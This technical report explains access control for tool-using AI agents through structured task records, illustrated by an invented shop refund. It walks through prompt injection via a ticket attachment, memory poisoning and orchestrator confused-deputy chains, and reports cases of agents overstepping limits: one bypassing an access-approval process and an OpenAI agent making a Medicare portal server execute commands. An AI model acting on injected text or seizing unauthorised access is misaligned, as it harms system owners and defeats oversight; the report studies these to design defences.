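# Access control for AI agents through structured task fields

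## Agents, tools and the task record

Access control determines who may use which resources of a computer system, and what they may do with them. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to carry out a task. These tools can read and change customer records, move money and send data out of a company. One way to limit what an agent can do is to require a structured record of the task before the agent may act, and to check each action against that record before it happens. The record specifies who asked, for what action, on which object and within what limits.

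Without a mechanism of this kind, agents tend to receive far more access than a task needs. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, describes current agent systems as all-or-nothing. A user who wants an agent to add one calendar entry must give it access to the whole calendar, and the agent can then read, move or delete every other entry. This description fits the default arrangement, in which a developer gives the model a list of tools and the model may call any of them with any values, but it is too sweeping as an account of the research. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys some forty finer-grained mechanisms.

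### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the runtime, carries out an agent's actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with plain text or with a tool call, a structured block that names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments. The application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle.

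Two features of this loop matter for access control. First, a program can inspect each call the model proposes and refuse it before it runs. Second, the result of every call is added to the same context as the user's request. If a tool returns a customer's letter, the model's next output depends on the letter as well as the request.

An application cannot always check a tool call before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the application sees the call. In those cases, the developer has to control access through whether and how they enable the tool.

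The model knows a tool only through its schema, a short machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Here is one for an invented refund tool, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Send a refund for an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
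      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "US dollars" },
      "destination": { "type": "string", "description": "Account that receives the money" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "destination"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This schema doesn't allow a call to omit the amount or put a word in its place. Calls reliably match the schema in OpenAI's strict mode, and otherwise match it on a best-effort basis. But a call that matches the schema can still contain the wrong values, such as an amount of 4,000 instead of 40, or a thief's account instead of the customer's.

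OpenAI also advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the order number is already known, for example, the developer's code should supply it to the refund function instead of the model. The guide presents this as a way to simplify the model's task, not as a security measure, but it also improves security because text in the context cannot change a value that the model doesn't provide.

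### An invented example

Dana, a hypothetical support clerk at an online shop, asks an agent to refund 40 dollars on order O-9931 and to correct the customer's delivery address using ticket T-4812. The ticket contains the customer's complaint and the correct address. Someone has also attached a message asking for the refund to go to another account, which Dana has not seen. She did not specify an account because the shop normally sends refunds to the account that paid for the order. Company policy limits any refund to 50 dollars.

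The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Effect | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | returns a ticket's text and attachments | ticket_id |
| read_order | returns the items, the price, the customer and the paying account | order_id |
| update_customer | changes one field in a customer's record | customer_id, field, new_value |
| issue_refund | sends money to an account | order_id, amount, destination |

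The agent should refund 40 dollars to the account that paid for O-9931, change the delivery address, and change nothing else. But after reading the ticket, it might propose sending the refund to the account in the attached message instead. That call would satisfy the schema, stay under the company limit, and match the order and amount Dana asked for, so nothing described so far would catch the wrong destination.

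### The task record

A task record is a structured statement of a task that must exist before the agent may call tools. Some papers call it a contract or a lease. Each named slot in it is a task field. In outline, the record for the invented example might look like this:

| Field | Refund | Address change |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Dana | Dana |
| Action | refund | change delivery address |
| Object | order O-9931 | the record of the customer on O-9931 |
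| Limits | 40 dollars, to the account that paid | delivery address only, value from T-4812 |
| Expiry | end of the working day | end of the working day |

The record governs the agent's work in a fixed sequence.

1. The runtime looks for a complete record. If a required field is empty, no call goes through, and the agent can only ask for what is missing.
2. A program validates the record. It confirms that O-9931 exists, that Dana may issue refunds, and that 40 dollars lies under the company's limit of 50.
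3. The program derives permissions from the record: read T-4812, read O-9931, change one field for one customer, send up to 40 dollars to one account.
4. The runtime checks each call that the model proposes, with its actual argument values, against those permissions. The refund to the account in the attached message fails here.
5. After a call that changes something, the runtime confirms the effect with the service concerned. Zhou and Zhang point out that a request which times out may still have gone through, so that a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

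The first step follows an old rule of security design. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access by default and state the conditions under which it is allowed. They reasoned that when a rule meant to permit access contains an error, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas an error in a rule meant to forbid access lets people in, and nobody notices in normal use.

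Taken literally, though, "no complete record, no call" would prevent Dana's task from starting, because the new address is in the ticket and the agent cannot read the ticket without a call. The rule therefore has to apply to each action separately, so that the record can be complete for reading T-4812 while the entry for the address change still lacks the new address. Zhou and Zhang suggest a similar arrangement called staged authorisation. The system first authorises limited exploration, the agent looks for a plan that fits the authority it already has, and any wider access requires a separate request to the user.

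This kind of record cannot ensure that the agent does the right thing. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge this limit in their own system, which ensures only that actions stay within the permissions a user gave. In their example, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. Giving the agent permission only to read and create events prevents the deletion, but the agent could still schedule the meeting at an unreasonable hour. Likewise, if Dana had typed the wrong order number, every check would have passed and the wrong customer would have received $40.

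### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A design that does not distinguish them soon goes wrong. *Authority* is all the resources that a person or program may access and all the effects it may produce. A *permission* is a unit of policy that allows one specific operation or access. A *grant* gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, by the user or an appointed reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens a grant.

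In the invented example, Dana has authority to refund up to 50 dollars on any order in the shop, and her grant to the agent covers 40 dollars on O-9931. The permission to call issue_refund with that order, that amount and the paying account is one of several units that put the grant into effect. If the agent finds that the customer is owed 45 dollars, company policy and Dana's authority would both allow the payment, but the grant does not, so the agent needs Dana's approval for the extra 5 dollars. A system that stored only the company limit would have issued the full refund without her approval.

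Saltzer and Schroeder treat a permission as a form of access, such as reading or writing. Sharma and Grossman, writing later, pair an action with a description of the resource, so permission to write to the calendar for 15 October does not cover 16 October. An agent needs these narrower permissions, because permission to "refund" without a specified order is close to the all-or-nothing access that Sharma and Grossman criticize.

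A tool's presence in an agent's list does not mean the agent is permitted to use it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is allowed to do, but common practice tends to blur the two. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them on its own. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. This provides a useful opportunity for approval but does not settle which calls the person should deny.

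### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage a program can do when it fails, and it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. For an agent, the difficulty is defining the job, because different plans for the same task can need different privileges. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It could process them locally, or fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. A system that limits permissions to exactly what the second plan needs follows the principle for that plan, but still exposes data that the task didn't require it to expose.

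Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder included accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. For an agent, this means checking each call, even if similar calls have passed before, and leaving no way around the check. If Dana's agent could run shell commands and found a password for the payment service in a file, it could bypass the rules on issue_refund. Even a call that passes the check can trigger further effects in other services, which Zhou and Zhang regard as one of the main obstacles to applying the principle to agents.

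Security engineers divide mediation between two components, whose standard definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A *policy decision point* computes access decisions by evaluating the policies that apply, and a *policy enforcement point* carries out those decisions when someone requests a protected object. In an agent system, the enforcement point acts after a call is proposed and before it runs. It holds the call, passes it to the decision point with the task record and the company's rules, and runs or refuses the function according to the answer. The two components may be in the same program or on different machines. Separating them lets a company write a rule once and apply it to many tools, and lets testers try thousands of calls on the decision code without moving any money.

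The model should be neither component. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts systems that leave authorisation to the agent's own reasoning at the lowest of five maturity levels. At the fourth level, a gateway outside that reasoning evaluates every call and refuses by default. In the invented example, the prompt's rule against refunds to unfamiliar accounts and the attached message are both text in the model's context, so which one the model follows is a matter of probability.

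### Where roles fall short

Many organisations already use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as support clerk, and everyone with that role receives them. This works tolerably well when people use programs whose steps a developer fixed in advance, but an agent plans its steps at run time. Zhou and Zhang contrast conventional distributed systems, where code fixes which component calls which, with agents, which assemble their sequence of calls from natural-language text that mixes instructions with outside material. Because nobody can predict exactly which permissions a task will use, administrators are tempted to give the agent the whole role. In the invented example, that would let the agent refund up to 50 dollars on any order in the shop while it handles one ticket. Creating a separate role for each task would avoid this, but it would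 leave administrators with more roles than they can maintain.

Roles also work only if the system knows whose role to apply. One agent may serve a whole department through a single account, and if that account holds everyone's permissions, a request from the most junior person runs with the rights of the most senior. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. AWS therefore recommends that each call include the identities of both the agent and the user behind the request.

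Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, draw a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask one agent for the same summary of a confidential financial report. The manager gets the figures, and the analyst gets an outline without figures or client names. They argue that static rules that only allow or deny cannot handle this, and that a reasoning engine should weigh the relationship, setting and purpose of each request. Theirs is a position paper, with no working system or measurements. Its example also concerns disclosure, where a partial answer makes sense, whereas a refund to the wrong account has no acceptable partial version. Li and colleagues also concede a good deal to the conventional view by isolating their engine from the main model because the main model is open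 to manipulation.

A less drastic fix is attribute-based access control, which Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define in a NIST guide. It bases each decision on attributes of the requester, the object and the operation, and sometimes on circumstances such as the time. Task fields can serve as further attributes, as they do in task-based access control, an older approach that ties permissions to a unit of work. Dana's role still matters, since she cannot authorize the agent to issue a refund that she could not issue herself.

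## How agents come to act without authority

Dana's agent can send the refund to a stranger only if something leads the model to propose the wrong call and that call carries credentials strong enough for the payment service to accept it. Common agent designs make both possible. They put text from every source into one context, where any of it can affect which tool the model chooses and which recipient it names. They also run the agent under an operator's or administrator's account, so whoever wrote the text that the model followed can act with that account's privileges.

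### One context for every source

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the moment at which an agent picks its next action as a formula:

*aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )*

Here *f* is the language model and *aₜ* is the action at step *t*. The model's inputs are the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Trₜ₋₁* (every earlier action and its result) and the memory *Mₜ*. Memory lasts from one task to the next and holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's preferences and summaries of past conversations. The sign ~ means the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can produce different actions.

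The formula doesn't specify which input may set which argument. Dana's request is *p*, while the ticket, its attachment and the order details all arrive in the trajectory. The new delivery address should come from the ticket, but the refund account should not. The account is an authority-bearing argument, one that determines whom or what a call affects, and how much. In an agent without further controls, any text in the context can supply the account.

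Agents also read tool descriptions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a malicious provider can write a description that encourages misuse or routes data to an attacker. A company that installs a third-party tool therefore lets the tool's author influence calls to all the other tools.

Developers now train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above third-party text, which reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions. Surapani and colleagues report this in their review of 89 sources, so their statement that a model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative, whatever its origin, is too strong. But an attacker can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If one attempt in fifty succeeded, someone who sent the shop a hundred independent tickets would have about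 an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong refund.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user. The message attached to ticket T-4812 is an attempt at this. As Surapani and colleagues recount, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker can inject a prompt without using the agent, by controlling a web page, email or document that the model will later process.

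Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They object that a common definition, which counts any data containing a prompt as an injection, ignores the circumstances. The words "delete file with ID 13" may belong to a legitimate clean-up or to sabotage, depending on who wrote them and what the user wanted. They define direct prompt injection separately, as a case where an authorised user's input conflicts with instructions of higher rank, such as the operator's.

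The two conditions give a sensible result for the invented ticket. Suppose the customer wrote, "Please send my parcels to this address from now on." This is an instruction from someone with no authority over the agent, but acting on it is not a breach, because Dana asked the agent to change the address. The attached message meets both conditions, so acting on it would be a breach. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming tickets would stop the theft, but would also keep the agent from doing half of Dana's task.

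Applying the definition while an agent runs is harder. A monitor would have to determine which input led to a call, where that input came from and what objective the agent was pursuing. Siu and colleagues describe ideal components, called oracle functions, that would supply these answers. They concede that real systems can only approximate them, because such systems must infer what happened inside a neural network. Comparing the account number in a refund call with the account that paid for the order requires no such inference.

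An injection can also take effect long after the agent reads it. If the agent saved a note that this customer's refunds go to the account in the attachment, it could send a refund there next month even though the new ticket contained no injection. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Patlan and colleagues in which agents could be more vulnerable to injection through memory than to direct injection, because the model treats a planted entry as established context. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who demonstrated a malicious instruction that copies itself from one agent to another.

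*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case on GitHub, a service that stores software code. Injected instructions led an agent to read sensitive files in a private repository and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading private files and publishing code are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent, but the harm came from doing one after the other.

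Surapani and colleagues point out that the damage an injection does depends mainly on the agent's authority at that moment, and much less on how clever the text is. If Dana's agent could only read tickets, the attached message could at worst spoil a summary.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their privileges on behalf of the wrong people long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy gives a "nearly true" account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

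The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse every name in SYSX either, because someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Dana's shop would have the same problem with a list of forbidden refund accounts, because a thief can always open another account.

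The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written but, according to Hardy, became wrong when the engineers added the licence. From then on the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Hardy called it a confused deputy for this reason.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a formal definition. A privilege is a pair *(o, r)*, an operation *o* on a resource *r*, and Priv(*X*) is the set of privileges that *X* holds. For a user *U* and a deputy *D*, a confused deputy occurs when all of the following are true:

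1. *(o, r)* ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. *(o, r)* ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. *D* executes *(o, r)* as a consequence of that request.

In Hardy's case, *U* is the Tymshare user, *D* is the compiler, *o* is writing and *r* is the billing file. The conditions don't require malice, so a good-faith request for something the user isn't entitled to also meets the definition if the deputy complies.

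For an agent, the result depends on whom the designer takes *U* to be. If *U* is the person who wrote the attached message, the invented theft meets the conditions, because that person cannot issue refunds from the shop, the agent can, and the message causes it to do so. The third condition has to be read loosely here, since the writer sent the message to the shop and may not have known that an agent would read it. According to Surapani and colleagues, one difference between agents and older deputies is that an agent receives the hostile request inside a document or a tool's result, whereas an older program would have received an explicit call.

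If *U* is Dana, the theft may not fit. Suppose the shop lets its clerks send a refund to any account, for customers whose cards have expired. Dana then has the privilege, so the first condition fails, and a check that tests only whether Dana could have made this payment allows it. Gallo's fuller model handles this by comparing each action with the privileges the user selected for that request, a subset he writes as *C₀*. For Dana, *C₀* corresponds to her grant, which covers only 40 dollars on O-9931 to the account that paid.

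Gallo also explains why valid credentials don't prevent the problem. An agent may hold its own service account, a token from the user and passwords for several other systems. If a service checks only whether the caller holds a credential that allows the operation, the agent can present any credential that does, including one unrelated to the request. Tying a token to a single holder stops a thief from using it, but it doesn't stop the agent, which is the rightful holder. Gallo proves that a system of this kind permits confused deputies, but does not prove that they will occur or estimate how often they do.

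### From reading invoices to making a payment

Surapani and colleagues combine mixed context and borrowed authority in a hypothetical example involving a company's invoices. The example includes an orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and gives parts of it to other agents.

1. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
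3. The text requests a side effect, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but does not pass on the limit that the task was read-only.
5. The downstream tool receives a valid credential and carries out the operation.
6. The service at the end confirms the caller's identity. It cannot tell that text from outside led the orchestrator beyond what the user delegated and the operator allowed.

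Step 4 is decisive because the orchestrator's new instruction for the finance sub-agent omits the read-only limit. The word "summarise" only implied that limit, and no component stored it as data that a program could check. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such chains. An orchestrator condenses the user's task and passes on a partial description, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user.

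Each later component can work as its designers intended. The finance sub-agent makes payments and receives a request from the orchestrator it normally serves. The payment service correctly identifies the caller. A company could withhold every payment tool from the agent that reads the inbox and still be exposed, because that agent can request a payment through another agent that has the tool. Later sections describe how to pass the read-only limit along with the request.

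Dana has a single agent, so nothing like step 4 happens in her case, but the attached message can still redirect the refund. Outside text can reach a strong credential when the limit is lost during a handover, or more directly when the agent that reads the text is given the credential.

The path would also be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the payment log would show a known program with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all environments. They caution that the sample may not be representative.

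An agent's access can also grow without an attack or any single improper request. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. No one has deployed new code, but the agent can now do things that no one considered when approving it. A token may also remain valid after the task that justified it has ended, and a call that was proper at the start of a task may be improper fifty steps later.

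### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes an example from his own testing. His team had an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, the address through which the application changes who may see what. Nobody had told it to do this, and no hostile text was involved. Vuppala names neither the model nor the product, so outsiders cannot check the story. The mechanism is still easy to follow, since the tester wanted access by the next day and the endpoint was a faster route than the approval process.

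Vuppala is mainly concerned with the credentials an agent already holds when someone makes such an attempt. He writes that teams often let an agent borrow a shared administrator account so that a demonstration works, and that afterwards a deadline, a persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions can lead to a real change of permissions. If the tester lacked the right to grant access and the assistant held an administrator's credentials, a successful attempt would have met all four of Gallo's conditions. The record would have looked normal because an administrator account had made the change. A detector for malicious text would have found nothing, since the tester had only mentioned a deadline. Vuppala therefore wants the application to refuse the call regardless of what prompted it.

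A far more serious case involved an agent that OpenAI was running internally. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (September 2026) reported Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's statement that the agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, while researching public medical spending. OpenAI replied that its models had tried to look up answers and had taken "actions we did not intend".

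Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November give more detail. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. In an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, OpenAI wrote that the model had used the portal's public reporting interface to get the server to execute its commands, and that it had done so without any private login. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or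 deleted data.

Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Two days after Albanese's statement, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest address that needed no login. On this reading, the agent may have only followed the website's instructions, and the files it wrote may have been chart images of a kind the portal produced on request. Martin wrote before the government tabled the documents, and OpenAI's email is hard to reconcile with this reading, because fetching a chart does not require making a server carry out instructions or creating a test file to read back. Services Australia also confirmed that a vulnerability existed. The two accounts may still be partly compatible, because the agent could have entered through the open guest address and then exploited a flaw behind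 it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote, so the account of what it did rests largely on OpenAI's own review.

Martin's article also contains evidence that the Medicare case was not isolated. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found signs that agents from groups previously attributed to OpenAI had probed several other sites in May and June. Their methods included SQL injection, which sends database commands through an input meant for ordinary data. According to Transluce, the agents did this during mundane data-retrieval tasks unrelated to computer security. OpenAI said much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

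The Medicare agent had no Australian official's password, so inherited credentials don't explain what happened. Gallo's definition fits if the portal's server is the deputy. The server could read its own internal files, and the agent's request caused it to do so even though the agent had no right to them. An agent can therefore misuse a deputy as well as be one. A task record limited to published statistics would have given OpenAI's runtime a basis for refusing such requests, but only if the runtime could distinguish a request for a report from one that carried commands. A tool that fetches any web address would not show the difference.

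Nobody stopped the agent at the time, and the incident went undiscovered for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Albanese said that investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

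### Finding dangerous paths before deployment

Reviewing tools one at a time will miss many of these paths. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented calendar assistant that has tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. It then emails a colleague about the change, giving the medical appointment as the reason in the subject line. Each tool works correctly and the user has approved the new time, but the assistant never asked whether it could disclose the reason.

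To anticipate such outcomes, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. STPA looks for harm in the interactions between parts of a system and does not assume that any single part has failed. For an agent, the analysis runs as follows:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, including those who never use it.
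2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Work out which behaviours of the agent could cause each loss.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that a program can check.

Applied to Dana's invented task, the first three steps might give this table:

| Person affected | What they value | Loss | Behaviour that could cause it |
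|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | getting the refund | someone else receives the money | issue_refund uses the account in the attached message |
| The customer | receiving parcels | parcels go to a stranger | update_customer writes an address from the attached message |
| The shop's owner | paying each debt once | the shop pays twice | the agent repeats issue_refund after a timeout |
| Dana | answering only for her own decisions | she gets the blame for a payment she did not request | the agent refunds more than 40 dollars |
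| Another customer | privacy and correct records | a stranger sees or changes their details | the agent reads or updates the wrong customer's record |

For each behaviour, the designer can then ask which text could lead the model to make the call and whose credential would let it succeed. For the misdirected refund, the text could come from the ticket, its attachment, the order record or a note in memory, and the credential is the shop's own access to the payment service, which accepts any account. Together, the text and the credential form a path that the designer needs to block. The same questions cover mistakes that involve no attacker. If the ticket mentions two orders, for example, the model may pick the wrong one.

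The designer should also examine what the agent can do by using tools in sequence. Suppose the shop tried to make refunds safer by removing the destination from issue_refund, so that the tool always pays the account in the customer's record. The model could no longer name a thief's account in a refund call. But update_customer edits the same record, and if it can change the payment account, the attached message could lead the agent to change the account and then issue the refund. The refund call would contain nothing suspicious, and a reviewer who looked only at issue_refund would approve the new design.

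Some requirements from the fourth step are not precise enough to enforce. For the calendar assistant, Doshi and colleagues start with the requirement that notification emails contain only essential details, and refine it into an information-flow rule that an email must exclude anything private to its recipient. A second requirement, that other attendees hear promptly about changes, becomes a sequence rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every update. Dana's shop could use both kinds of rule. "Refunds must go to the right person" becomes a rule that no value from a ticket may reach the destination argument, and "The shop must not pay twice" becomes a rule that the task may include only one successful refund on O-9931.

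Doshi and colleagues tested their rules by modelling the system in Alloy, a formal logic language, and using a program to search every possible run up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found a run in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the people involved. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers analysed a model of the tools, not a working agent. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels for which data is private and which sources can be trusted.

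The method also depends on the designer thinking of the right people and losses. Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent with a very wide scope. Dana's agent has four tools, and a designer could work through their combinations in an afternoon. An agent that researches medical spending on the open web could affect the operators of every site it might visit. Its designer would have had to think of Services Australia before the agent found its portal.

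## Choosing the fields and what a schema can check

Most of the harmful behaviours a designer would list for Dana's agent are tool calls with one wrong value, such as a stranger's account or an amount above 40 dollars. The exception is a correct call that runs twice. The designer can therefore choose the task fields by asking which values of each tool argument could cause a loss.

### Sorting tools and arguments

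*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents that work across several online services, divides tools into query tools, which read from outside systems, and effect tools, which send information, change records, start payments or otherwise alter something outside the agent. In the invented shop, read_ticket and read_order are query tools, while update_customer and issue_refund are effect tools. The record can require little before a read but should require much more before a change.

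Designers should classify a tool by what it can do, whatever its name suggests. A tool that fetches any web address looks like a query tool, but an agent can use it to send customer data to a stranger by writing the data into the address.

Models do not reliably take extra care on their own when a task calls for a change. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in which a careful agent would refuse or ask. The models held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that called for a change and 61.8 per cent of those that called only for information.

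Within each tool, Liao and colleagues separate authority-bearing arguments, such as an email's recipient, a transfer amount or a file path, from payload arguments. A payload argument carries content, such as a message body or a note, without setting the object or scope of the effect. Sorting the invented shop's arguments gives this table:

| Tool | Authority-bearing | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | ticket_id | none |
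| read_order | order_id | none |
| update_customer | customer_id, field, new_value (for an address) | new_value (for a free-text note) |
| issue_refund | order_id, amount, destination | none |

The argument `new_value` is easy to misclassify as content. Here it holds a delivery address, which determines who receives the customer's parcels. If the same tool edited a note on the customer's file, `new_value` would be payload. A designer with a general-purpose tool like this one can either split it into several tools or let the classification depend on the value of `field`.

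Payload can also do harm, as when the calendar assistant's email disclosed a medical appointment. Liao and colleagues leave such leaks to other controls, but their framework holds a call for the user's confirmation if its payload comes from outside, lacks the user's explicit authorisation and matches a known risk pattern, such as an active script.

### The fields and the schema

Every authority-bearing argument of an effect tool needs either a field in the record or a rule that code can use to compute its value. A few more fields govern the task as a whole.

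| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Requester | Without it, the only authority the system can check is that of the agent's own account. |
| Action | It rules out every other change the agent's tools could make. |
| Object identifier | "The customer's order" may match several orders, while O-9931 matches one. |
| Recipient or destination | It determines who gains from the action. |
| Amount | It limits the loss from a single mistake. |
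| Number of uses | A call that is correct once may be a loss the second time. |
| Expiry | A record for a finished task should not authorise calls next month. |
| Approval reference | It points to a person's confirmation when the task goes beyond the original grant. |

The best evidence for including an object identifier comes from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested coding agents on 69 families of software operations tasks, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when their instructions didn't specify the target. Cues about how much damage an action could do had surprisingly little effect on whether the agents went ahead.

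Here is a schema for the shop's task records, in the same JSON format as the refund tool's:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "requester":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^S-[0-9]{3}$" },
    "ticket_id":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^T-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "order_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^O-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "expires_at": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
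    "refund": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "amount":       { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 50 },
        "destination":  { "type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^AC-[0-9]{8}$" },
        "max_uses":     { "const": 1 },
        "approval_ref": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^AP-[0-9]{6}$" }
      },
      "required": ["amount", "destination", "max_uses"],
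      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "customer_change": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer_id": { "type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{5}$" },
        "field":       { "enum": ["delivery_address", "phone_number"] },
        "new_value":   { "type": ["string", "null"], "maxLength": 200 },
        "max_uses":    { "const": 1 }
      },
      "required": ["customer_id", "field", "new_value", "max_uses"],
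      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["requester", "ticket_id", "order_id", "expires_at"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each inner block is named after its action, and the schema rejects unknown fields, so the only actions a record can contain are a refund and a change to a customer's details. An enumeration, marked "enum", limits a field to a fixed list of values. The list for customer changes omits the payment account, which prevents an agent from editing that account and then issuing a refund to it.

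Three fields accept null, which here means "not known yet". When Dana submits her request, the record contains her staff number, ticket T-4812, order O-9931, an expiry time, an amount of 40 and the choice of delivery_address. The refund account (destination), the customer number and the new address are still null. The runtime lets the agent read the ticket and the order, but refuses issue_refund while destination is null. If the schema required destination to be a string, a model filling in the record would have to write one even if it didn't know the account.

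The approval_ref field is optional because most refunds don't need it. If the customer turns out to be owed 45 dollars, the field would point to Dana's confirmation of the extra 5.

### What validation catches and what it misses

A validator is a program that compares a record or a tool call with its schema. These invented records show its reach:

| Fault in the record | Validator's decision |
|---|---|
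| amount is missing from the refund | rejects |
| amount is "forty" | rejects, wrong type |
| amount is 4,000 | rejects, above the maximum |
| field is payment_account | rejects, not in the enumeration |
| a field called priority appears | rejects, unknown field |
| amount is 45, though Dana asked for 40 | accepts |
| order_id is O-9913, another customer's order | accepts |
| expires_at lies in the past | accepts |
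| destination is the account in the attached message | accepts |

The faults that the schema accepts are all well-formed values that are false or unauthorised. A tighter pattern for account numbers would not exclude the thief's account, because it is a real account, and the bank would confirm that it exists if the shop asked. It is the wrong account for order O-9931, and the shop can find that out only by checking its own data.

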